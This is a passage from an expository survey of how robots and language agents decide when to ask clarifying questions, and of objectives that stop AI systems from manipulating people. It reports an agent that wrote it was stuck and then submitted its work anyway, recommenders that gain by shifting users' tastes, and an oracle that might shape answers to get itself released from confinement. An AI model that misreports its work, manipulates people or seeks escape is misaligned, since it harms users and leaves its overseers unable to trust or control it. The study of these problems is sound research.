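In one kitchen trial, someone told the robot to "Put the soda in the drawer" when there were two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask which one. The trial was a success because the person did mean the top drawer. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. A robot with that bias can do well on average and still never discover that someone prefers the other drawer.

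### What later systems improved

Success rates and help rates don't show whether a robot's questions were necessary. Liang and colleagues therefore measured how often the robot asked about a request that was already clear, and how often it was wrong or overconfident when it did not ask. They also measured how often the prediction set contained exactly the valid options.

Their own method gives the language model worked examples. People mark the valid options for a batch of training requests, and the model generates an explanation of why those options are valid. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model uses them to reason about the request before scoring the options. It can then use conformal prediction, as KnowNo does, or list the options it predicts are valid. This second approach, called direct prediction, has no guarantee.

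The figures below are for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household requests, some with safety hazards. The target for the two conformal methods was 85%.

| Method | Right option in the set | Asked | Asked about a clear request | Wrong or overconfident when it didn't ask | Set exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Introspective Planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
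| Introspective Planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

KnowNo roughly met its target, but it asked questions about half of the clear requests. Introspective reasoning removed most of those questions and kept the guarantee. The direct version, which has no guarantee, did best on every measure of quality, which complicates the case for conformal prediction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work. The direct version's results cover only the requests they tested, whereas the guarantee applies to any request from the same source, so a designer has to decide how much that wider coverage matters.

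In a separate test with only safety-critical requests, KnowNo's coverage was 83%, close to the target. However, 64% of its sets included an unsafe option, compared with 6% for direct prediction. Coverage only requires the set to include the right option, so the set can also include unsafe ones, such as putting a plastic tray in the oven.

Another approach is to train the model to produce smaller prediction sets. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner to reduce the fraction of steps that need human help, then applies conformal prediction in the usual way. It reports substantially lower help rates than other kinds of fine-tuning.

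Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their robot draws several possible movements from its control system and predicts the outcome of each. A model that handles images and text describes these outcomes briefly and scores them against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". Conformal prediction then selects the set of options that remain plausible. If the set contains one movement, the robot acts. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to physically correct its movements and learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that used uncalibrated scores.

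Yuan and colleagues also changed how calibration treats a request with several suitable options. KnowNo uses the suitable option with the highest score, but they use the one with the lowest, which lowers the cut-off enough that all the suitable options tend to pass it. With two drawers, the robot should therefore be more likely to ask which one. It will presumably also ask more often when either would do.

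Independent testing has been less encouraging. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with an ambiguous and a clear version. They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with four language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. All the methods performed poorly, and the researchers concluded that the models' raw probabilities are likely a poor measure of uncertainty. The coverage guarantee holds even with poor scores, but robots that rely on them will ask at the wrong times.

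Ivanova and colleagues also argue that ambiguity alone isn't a reason to ask. A robot should ask which mug someone wants, because preferences vary, but it shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. They object less to obvious questions when safety is involved.

By late 2026, KnowNo serves more as the standard point of comparison than as a system to deploy. Its successors have mostly kept its rule of asking when the prediction set has more than one member and worked on the scores used to build that set. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) instead criticises how KnowNo asks. KnowNo assumes that people always answer correctly, so it does nothing to make its questions easy to answer.

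### Why coverage doesn't guarantee a good decision

KnowNo uses only the model's scores and the cut-off to decide whether to ask. It doesn't use the payoffs, the penalty for asking or a prediction of what the person will say, so it doesn't calculate the value of information. It can therefore ask when that value is too low to justify asking, or act without asking when the value is high enough, even if the model's scores are accurate probabilities.

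KnowNo can make the robot ask even when the answer shouldn't change what it does. Suppose someone who wants the white bowl would be almost as happy with the blue one, so bringing them the blue bowl has a payoff of 8 instead of −20, and all other payoffs stay the same. The scores are still 0.6 and 0.4, both above the cut-off of 0.30, so KnowNo asks. But the robot should bring the blue bowl whatever the person says, so the value of information is zero. Even after the robot hears "white", the expected payoff is 8.3 for the blue bowl and only 5.7 for the white one, because the person may have misspoken. Bringing the blue bowl without asking has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. KnowNo asks and then brings whichever bowl the person names, which has an expected payoff of about 7.1 after the cost of asking.

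KnowNo can also act without asking when a small chance of error carries a large loss. Suppose the scores are now 0.95 for blue and 0.05 for white, and anyone who wants the white bowl has a severe allergy to something left in the blue one, so bringing them the blue bowl has a payoff of −1,000. Only blue clears the cut-off, so KnowNo brings it, for an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. If the robot instead asked the neutral question, brought the blue bowl on hearing "blue" and did nothing on hearing "white", its expected payoff would be 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 − 1 = 2.55. KnowNo's guarantee still holds, because a 5% chance of error is within the 10% that the designer allowed.

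Setting a lower error target when the stakes are high helps little with only the 19 calibration cases above. A 5% target makes q̂ the largest number on the list, 0.88, so the cut-off becomes 0.12 and the white bowl, at 0.05, is still left out. Any stricter target would need a 20th number, and without one the robot has to keep every option and ask about everything. More calibration cases would allow a finer choice, but someone would still have to decide which requests are dangerous and how much error to allow for each, which is the kind of judgement about payoffs that the method was supposed to avoid. Ivanova and colleagues mention a 2024 variant of KnowNo, by Lidard and colleagues, that takes the risk of a wrong action into account.

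Leaving out the person's reaction causes a separate problem. In the earlier example, three-quarters of the people who want the white bowl say "blue" because they think the robot can't reach the white one. At the original scores, both bowls are always in the set, so coverage is 100%, but a robot that does what it hears brings the right bowl only 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 64% of the time. Ren and colleagues list human error among the things future versions should model. Until then, KnowNo will keep asking such people however misleading their answers are, just as it would if the robot's objective gave it no credit for anything they said.

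## Clarification and escalation by language agents

A language agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a code editor or a database. Most of these agents do not calculate the value of asking a question or use a calibrated threshold to decide when to ask. They ask because an instruction or their training has made a question a likely next message. Some training methods reward a question based on the reply it gets, while others reward features of the question itself, regardless of the reply.

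### How agents come to ask

The simplest method is to prompt the agent to ask about anything unclear. Prompting doesn't train the model, so the result depends on how it already tends to behave. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary training discourages questions. In the usual procedure, people compare possible next messages, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A confident answer looks more complete than a question at that point, because the benefit of a question only appears two messages later.

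Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on labels that take the later messages into account. They start with a factual question that has several accepted answers and create one simulated user for each answer. The model asks a clarifying question, each user replies, and the model gives each user a final answer. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. If a direct answer would satisfy as many users, they label the direct answer as the better response.

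In the bowl example, six of ten hypothetical users want the blue one. Bringing the blue bowl straight away satisfies 60% of users, and asking the neutral question first satisfies 90%, so the label is to ask. But the tie-break is the only penalty for asking, so the label would be the same if asking satisfied only 61%.

On 1,960 test questions, models trained this way scored 4–5% higher than models trained on ordinary labels, on a measure that compares their answers with the ones users wanted. They were also 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated.

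This training rewards a question for its effect on the reply, since a question scores well only if the replies lead to better answers. A leading question that made users misstate their wishes would score badly, because the final answer is judged against what each user wanted at the start. That protection would disappear if real users rated the conversation after a question had changed what they wanted.

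Reinforcement learning lets a model try many questions and rewards the good ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used it on software and database tasks from which annotators had removed necessary facts or made them vague. A second language model plays the person and has a list of what is missing. It supplies an item when a question targets it and replies "irrelevant question" to anything else.

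The agent earns 0.3 for each question that uncovers a missing fact and loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earns a reward equal to the fraction of missing facts it found. The reward therefore depends on getting useful replies but not on using them well. Even so, after training on 120 tasks, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and completed more of the 30 held-out tasks in each field. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

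Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, leave the reply out of the reward altogether. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask about incomplete software bug reports. Another language model scores its questions on four points:

- they don't ask for something the report already says;
- they aren't generic or repetitive;
- the complete version of the report contains the answers;
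- they seek the kinds of information that tend to help, such as error messages.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues considered rewarding completed repairs instead, but scoring each set of questions would then have required a full coding run, and the result wouldn't have shown which question helped.

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete bug reports, with GPT-5 playing the user. A separate coding agent fixed 92 of the bugs after CLARITI's questions, 89 after GPT-5's and 56 with no questions. With the complete reports, it fixed 104. The three-bug difference between CLARITI and GPT-5 means little, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the number of fixes fell to 61. So a reward can ignore the person's actual answers, but it still has to include a prediction of what the person can answer.

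An agent can use a tool call to ask a person a question in the middle of a task. The program running the agent pauses, shows the person the question, and returns the reply as the tool's output. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such a tool. The tool does not itself provide a reward, so whether the agent uses it well depends on the agent's training and instructions.

### Coding agents with missing requirements

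Trinh and colleagues also tested how well existing models use such a tool. Their benchmark has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, with 1,131 gaps between them. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, told everything | Database, had to ask | Software, told everything | Software, had to ask |
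|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude often did. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

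The completion rates make it look as if the agents asked less often than they did, because a task has three to five gaps and the agent must resolve all of them to pass. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If an agent resolved each gap independently with that probability, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only about 14% of the time.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer jobs and found a smaller deficit. They built 100 tasks from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, with no limit on how long, and then writes the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, and a second copy of the model checks each reply before the agent sees it.

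The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 of the 100 jobs, and the worst completed 39. Li and colleagues ran two of the weaker models under three conditions to measure how much the questions helped.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 71 of 100 |

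Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance the models lost when requests were incomplete. But the instructions explicitly required the agents to clarify critical details, so this test measures how well they ask when told to. In the earlier benchmark, the agents had to notice on their own, mid-task, that they needed to ask. The two tests also used different models and simulated people, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much models have improved.

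Even when the client fully disclosed an initially hidden requirement, the agent gave a wrong account of it in 2.8–6.4% of cases across the nine models.

### Ask2Decide

People also leave out facts that make no difference, and a good agent shouldn't ask about them. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that assigns a value to each missing fact. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses, and three roles.

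- **The agent** is the language model under test. It receives a short request and a set of records that are incomplete or out of date. It can ask questions, run optimisation software and submit plans.
- **The operator** is a real or simulated person with notes about today's conditions, such as "vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00".
- **The judge** scores each plan under the true conditions. The agent never sees the score.

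The operator can send up to 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects. For example, the operator will say when vehicle 1 has to be back but won't answer "any other constraints?", because one broad question could otherwise reveal every note. The agent is told that its first plan counts. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice, and the judge scores the final plan separately.

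To price a fact, the researchers first need a measure of how bad a plan is. Let f(x; θ) be the cost of plan x under conditions θ, and let z(θ) be the cost of the best possible plan. The loss is

ℓ(x; θ) = min{1, (f(x; θ) − z(θ)) / |z(θ)|},

so a plan that costs 20% more than the best one has a loss of 0.2. A plan that breaks a constraint has a loss of 1.

An agent that doesn't know whether fact h is true faces one of two sets of conditions, θ₀ without the fact or θ₁ with it, and must choose one plan for both. The regret of not knowing h is

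Δ(h) = min over x of max{ℓ(x; θ₀), ℓ(x; θ₁)}.

For each plan, the solver takes the larger of the two losses, then finds the plan where that loss is smallest. If one plan is best under both sets of conditions, the regret is zero and the agent does not need to ask.

A fact can be bad news without being useful, as in a task about blending candy. The best possible profit today is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup still had the price in the records, but the best recipe would be the same. Learning the new price can't improve the plan, so the regret for this fact is 0. The true price of maltose also lowers the profit, but it changes the best recipe, and its regret is 0.093.

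How much an agent loses by not knowing a fact depends on what else it knows. In one task, not knowing vehicle 1's deadline leads to a regret of 0.353 if the agent has only the records, but 0.007 if it also knows all the other notes. Not knowing the limit on how long each passenger can ride leads to a regret of 0 in the first case and 0.141 in the second. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate both figures for every fact.

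Many important facts also have a "twin", a similar fact about another object that has zero regret on both measures. For example, vehicle 2 also has a deadline, but the same plan is best with or without it. Of the 235 hidden facts, 131 matter and 95 are twins. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about the 131 that matter much more often than about the twins.

Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't use probabilities. For the two bowls, the regret of not knowing which one the person wants is 1, the maximum, and it would still be 1 if the robot were 99% sure. Regret also leaves out the burden of asking and the chance of a wrong answer. It is a good way to tell whether a fact could matter, but it isn't enough for an agent to decide whether to interrupt someone.

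Tang and colleagues first had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. The people wrote short replies, and after a wrong plan they often said only that it was wrong. They left out the fact that would have corrected the plan in 43% of those replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which left out that fact in 48%, and then tested four models with this operator.

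| Model | Questions per task | First plans that broke a constraint | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact | Asked about facts that matter | Asked about twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 25 of 43 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 34 of 43 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 35 of 43 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 42 of 43 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 2% | 0% |

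All four models planned far better when they had the facts, so missing information hurt their results more than poor planning did. Three of them asked questions regularly, but they missed more than 60% of the important facts and asked about those facts only slightly more often than about the twins. On the 17 larger tasks in the main set, that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there but learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

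Rejections helped the agents recover, and the agents' final plans had losses between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing, cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62, because a rejection is a clue that something in the records is wrong. Scoring only the final plan would therefore hide most of the differences in how the models asked.

First plans may break fewer constraints when the operator is a real person. With DeepSeek as the agent, the first plan broke a constraint in 26 of the 79 human sessions, compared with 32 of 66 runs with the ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues say they would need matching human sessions to know how either simulated operator affects the scores. The main results also come from a single run per task, and the rule against broad questions makes the simulated operator less helpful than many people would be. A real dispatcher asked "Is anything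 different today?" would probably mention the vehicle that has to be back early.

### How often deployed agents stop

Companies that run agents have data on real users, though nobody can calculate the regret of each question in their work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced people did so in about 9%.

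In 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

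| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
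| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In 48% of the stops, Claude offered a choice or clarified a request, both of which seek information about what the person wants. The 32% of interruptions that supplied context or corrections may include cases where Claude should have asked. The data don't show how many, because they record only the questions Claude asked.

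Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode. Anthropic's 5–9% is the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent, so the two figures are not comparable. Both companies are describing their own products.

### Escalation as a procedure

An agent that needs a decision from someone else has to know when to stop, whom to contact, what to do in the meantime and what to do if no reply comes.

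Some agents must ask for permission before taking any action on a fixed list. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent needs permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside its starting directory, though users can turn on automatic approval. Cursor's Auto-review mode instead uses a classifier, a separate model that blocks actions it rates as too risky. Fixed lists are easier to check than classifiers, but they treat harmless and dangerous edits alike, and too many routine requests can tire people until they approve without reading.

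When Cursor's classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often narrow the action or find a safer way to do the job without involving a person. If the agent still needs a decision, it should contact someone with the authority to make it, who may not be the person who assigned the task. For example, a dispatcher can report that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but perhaps only a manager can let it stay out longer. The agent should tell that person which decision it needs, what the options are and what it will do if it gets no reply.

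While the agent waits for an answer, it can continue with work that is easy to undo and useful whatever the answer is. A robot waiting to hear which bowl the person wants can fetch the milk, but it shouldn't pour it into the blue bowl.

An agent that expects the person to leave should ask early. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, on average 69% of the requirements that clients added after the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. But early questions can't cover everything. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not explore the databases, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. An agent doing a long job therefore needs a way to reach a person after it starts work.

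These benchmarks offer little guidance on what an agent should do when a person doesn't reply. The simulated person in Trinh and colleagues' test always replies, and Li and colleagues leave different patterns of client availability to future work. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), usefully separates what an agent believes about a person from a record of what the person has permitted. An ignored request can change the agent's beliefs, for instance about whether the person is busy, but only verified consent can add a permission to the record.

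The chance of silence also affects the expected payoff of asking. Suppose there is a probability s that the person doesn't reply to the neutral question about the bowls, whichever bowl they want. If the robot does nothing after a silence, asking has an expected payoff of 7(1 − s) − 1, which is positive when s is below 6/7, or about 86%. If it brings the blue bowl after a silence, the expected payoff falls to 7(1 − s) − 2s − 1, which is positive only when s is below two-thirds. When s is one-half, the expected payoff is 2.5 if the robot does nothing after a silence and 1.5 if it brings the blue bowl.

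A robot that has asked which bowl to use should do nothing by default until it gets an answer, but doing nothing can be the worst option when a task is already under way. For example, a robot that has turned on the stove can't wait indefinitely for a reply. The designer should choose a fallback before the agent starts, such as turning off the heat or passing the request to a second person after a set time. The designer should also decide how the agent handles late replies, since someone else may have put the blue bowl in the dishwasher by the time the person says "blue".

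## Choosing which effects on people the objective leaves out

Suppose the household robot can praise the blue bowl instead of asking. Praise doesn't reduce the payoff, and it raises the probability that the person wants the blue bowl from 0.6 to 0.9. Praising the blue bowl and then bringing it has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, compared with 6 for asking the neutral question. A robot that maximises its expected payoff will therefore talk the person into wanting the blue bowl instead of asking which one they want.

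A designer can prevent this with a causal cut, which changes the model that scores the robot's actions by removing a link through which they affect the person. The model still needs a value for what the person wants, so it uses what the person would have wanted if the robot had followed a baseline, which is a default action or policy. If the baseline is silence, the model sets the probability that the person wants the blue bowl at 0.6, whatever the robot says. Praising the blue bowl and bringing it then scores −2, which is worse than doing nothing.

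Most influence-ignoring objectives follow this recipe. They differ in which link they cut and in what they put in its place.

### Scoring an action against a baseline

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, gives a compact formula. Let a be an action, â the default action, b the thing the agent must not use as a lever, and S the payoff. The agent chooses the action that maximises

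Σ P(b | â) × E[S | b, a],

with the sum running over the possible values of b. The probabilities come from the default action and the payoffs come from the action under consideration. For praising and bringing the blue bowl, this is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. With a in place of â, the formula gives the ordinary expected payoff of 7.

The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues extends this to many steps. It counts only the effects of an action that follow permitted causal paths. Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, which holds everything else. They score an action a by the total reward that would follow if the agent took a and then continued with its expected policy, while Z took the values it would have had under the default action ā. This score is written U(a, Z_ā). They cut the causal arrows from actions to later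 values of Z, and also those from the robust part to later values of Z. Without the second cut, a recommender could still gain by changing something robust, such as how often people visit, that then changes their tastes.

The new objective is meant to remove an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if its best expected payoff would change when that variable alone took the value it would have had under some other action. When the robot praises the blue bowl and brings it, its expected payoff is 7. If the person's wish were instead what it would have been after silence, the expected payoff would be −2. The new objective gives a score of −2 in both cases, so the robot no longer has the incentive.

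Someone still has to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues list five reasons why a designer may be unable or unwilling to reward a state directly:

- there may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with political views;
- a ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to write it down;
- the state may be the machinery that delivers the reward, which an agent could alter so that it no longer punishes tampering;
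- the law may forbid the reward, as when an agent would profit from moving a market price;
- the designers may want a division of roles, like judges who apply the law without weighing its political consequences.

They call the choice a complicated ethical decision, and the mathematics does nothing to settle it.

### Three ways to fill the gap

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines and try all of them in their recommender simulation.

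| Baseline | What replaces the real value | In the simulation | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | What the state would have become under a trusted default policy | Tastes as they would develop under random recommendations | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State | What an assumed rule predicts from the current state | Each user's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more preferred at every step | The designer knows how the state tends to change |
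| Fixed value | A recorded value, such as the one at the start | Tastes as they were at the start | The state changes little and someone can record it |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rough substitutes for it. A fixed value is the easiest to supply but goes out of date. For example, a recommender that scores posts in December by what someone liked in January will ignore a hobby the person has since taken up without the recommender's influence.

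The replacement value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose a monthly survey of users supplies the "fixed" tastes, and in the model this month's posts can affect next month's survey. The recommender then again has an incentive to change users' tastes, this time by influencing their survey answers.

The score is also hard to measure. An experiment can compare users who saw a post with users who didn't, but it can't produce a user who saw the post and whose tastes then developed as if they hadn't seen it. Experiments alone can't identify the score beyond effects one step ahead, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues accept that some estimates will be inaccurate, but argue that even the inaccurate ones remove the incentive, because no chain of arrows in the scoring model leads from the action to the delicate state.

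### Barging someone into the river

A toy experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how such an agent behaves. The agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is slow, and a person is blocking the short route, which runs beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
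| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person lands in the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, then takes the short way, and earns a total of 10. The influence-ignoring agent uses a fixed-value baseline, so it scores every plan as though the person will stay where they are now. Under that assumption, neither barging nor taking the short way gains anything, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

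If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the influence-ignoring agent takes the short way, even though it would not have tried to make the person fall. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately took the short way, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They also scored each agent on a corrected reward that deducts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scored −1, the influence-ignoring agent scored 1, and the version with random actions scored 0.9. The last agent would have scored lower if it had not taken the short way after an accident.

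They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, and it probably is for an ice cream. But the agent also gains nothing by pulling the person out of the water. And if the long way had a variant worth 1.1 that happened to push the person into the river, the agent would choose it, because the push doesn't enter the score.

### When side effects do the damage

The objective therefore protects a delicate state only if that state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Making someone type "Delete my_repo" before a program erases their work prevents accidents but won't stop an intruder, while requiring a secret password helps against both. Their method suits states that are safe but not secure, such as a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives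 random fumbling.

The recommender simulation does not meet this condition, so tastes drifted there even without an incentive to change them. Accuracy itself adds to the drift, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often. All three baselines slowed the drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly more effective, and each added less than 15% to the training time. As intended, none of them noticeably changed how users' loyalty to the platform developed, because the researchers had not classed loyalty as delicate.

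Context-swapping, an older remedy, moves each recommender to a different population of users at every step, so that it doesn't benefit from the tastes it has shaped. Users' tastes drifted less at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later, these recommenders became more accurate than those that weren't swapped, and tastes ended up drifting further.

Finding an ordinary behaviour that harms a state proves that the state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a state is stable. They hypothesise that political preferences may be fairly stable because these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also give a counterexample, in which the posts that most interest someone, given what they already believe, might also be the ones that radicalise them.

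### When the system learns the wrong lesson from its data

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that a cut can fail to do even what it was designed to do. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players so as to sell weapons. A new player knows that a longsword and a flashy mace are equally good and that the mace costs more. If the game matches this player with an expert who wields the mace, the player loses, decides that the mace must be better, and buys it.

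Suppose the designers want to stop the system from leading players to overrate the mace, so they have it predict purchases as though the player still rated the weapons equally. But watching an expert with a mace also teaches the player how to use one, so the system must now predict what a player would buy after learning to use the mace without coming to overrate it. Its data contain no such players, only those who learned to use the mace and overrate it, and those who did neither.

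| Opponent's weapon | Player learns to use | Player's rating | Player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | the longsword | both equal | the longsword |
| Mace | the mace | mace is better | the mace |

These data perfectly fit both a model in which purchases follow ratings and one in which they follow skills. If the system learns the first model, it predicts that the player with the original rating will buy the longsword, and the cut works. If it learns the second, it predicts that the player will buy the mace, and it keeps matching people with mace experts as it did before the cut. The problem disappears when a flashy sword and a plain one replace the sword and the mace, because the player learns the same skill from either opponent.

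More data may not help much, because the missing combination might appear only in a very unusual player, such as an artist who never noticed how strong the weapons were and bought the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on that one player. Armstrong's formula has the same requirement, since any value of b that can occur under the default action must also be possible under the action being scored. If praise always won people over, the robot could never observe someone who had heard the praise and still wanted the white bowl.

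One of the researchers behind the original redesign replied that an agent with no control incentive could always still have influence, and added the word "instrumental" to the term to make that clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger goes further, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating people on purpose. He seems right about systems that learn the scoring model from their own records. His objection is weaker in the barging world, where the designers wrote the rules and can compute the unobserved case.

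Koen Holtman, who has designed similar agents, replied to Armstrong and Gorman that such a cut suppresses an incentive rather than removing it. In his example of what the cut does achieve, a site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who does becomes fond of pandas and clicks all the rest. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the recommender ignores the change of opinion, its estimate for the panda posts drops to about 0.66 clicks, and it shows cats. But if every available post changes people's opinions, no way of scoring the posts will prevent that change.

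Holtman would also treat the player's skill as delicate and hold it fixed. Each variable treated this way leaves the system less able to sell anything, and he points out that a designer who adds enough of them might as well pick opponents at random.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and Gorman suggest using a random event, independent of everything the agent does, to determine which effects the objective leaves out, as in the counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and the worry is that it will choose answers for their effect on the reader, perhaps to persuade the reader to release it from confinement.

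Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to hide a small random share of the answers from everyone. They call this an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other episodes the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle reports its honest expectation. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing a reader.

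One experiment trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicts 6, it makes 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that were hidden but not for those people read, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if no one read the prediction. A network rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would do best to predict 10.5, which would then come true. Armstrong suggests using the gap between these two predictions, 6 and 10.5, to measure how much room there is for manipulation.

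The design has a narrow range of use. An automatic system must be able to check the answer without anyone reading it, and the oracle must not be able to corrupt that system. To ask whether a treatment works, people have to commit to testing it even if they never see the prediction. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. The oracle has no reason to ask for clarification, since someone would have to read its question to reply.

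### Cutting the last link instead of the first

Commenting on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman compares the counterfactual oracle and LCDT (lonely causal decision theory) by which link each one cuts between a message and a reader's decision. The message reaches the reader, who forms a view and then makes a decision. The counterfactual oracle cuts the first link, so in the episodes that count, the message reaches nobody. LCDT cuts the last link, the one leading into the decision. The oracle's cut actually happens in some episodes, which provides data about the world without a reader, while LCDT's cut exists only in the model the agent uses to choose.

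An LCDT agent starts with a causal diagram that marks every decision, including other people's and its own later ones. On each path from its present decision to another decision, it deletes the last arrow. It then gives the other decision a fixed probability distribution, calculated from its prior estimate of what it will do itself, and picks the action with the best result in the altered diagram.

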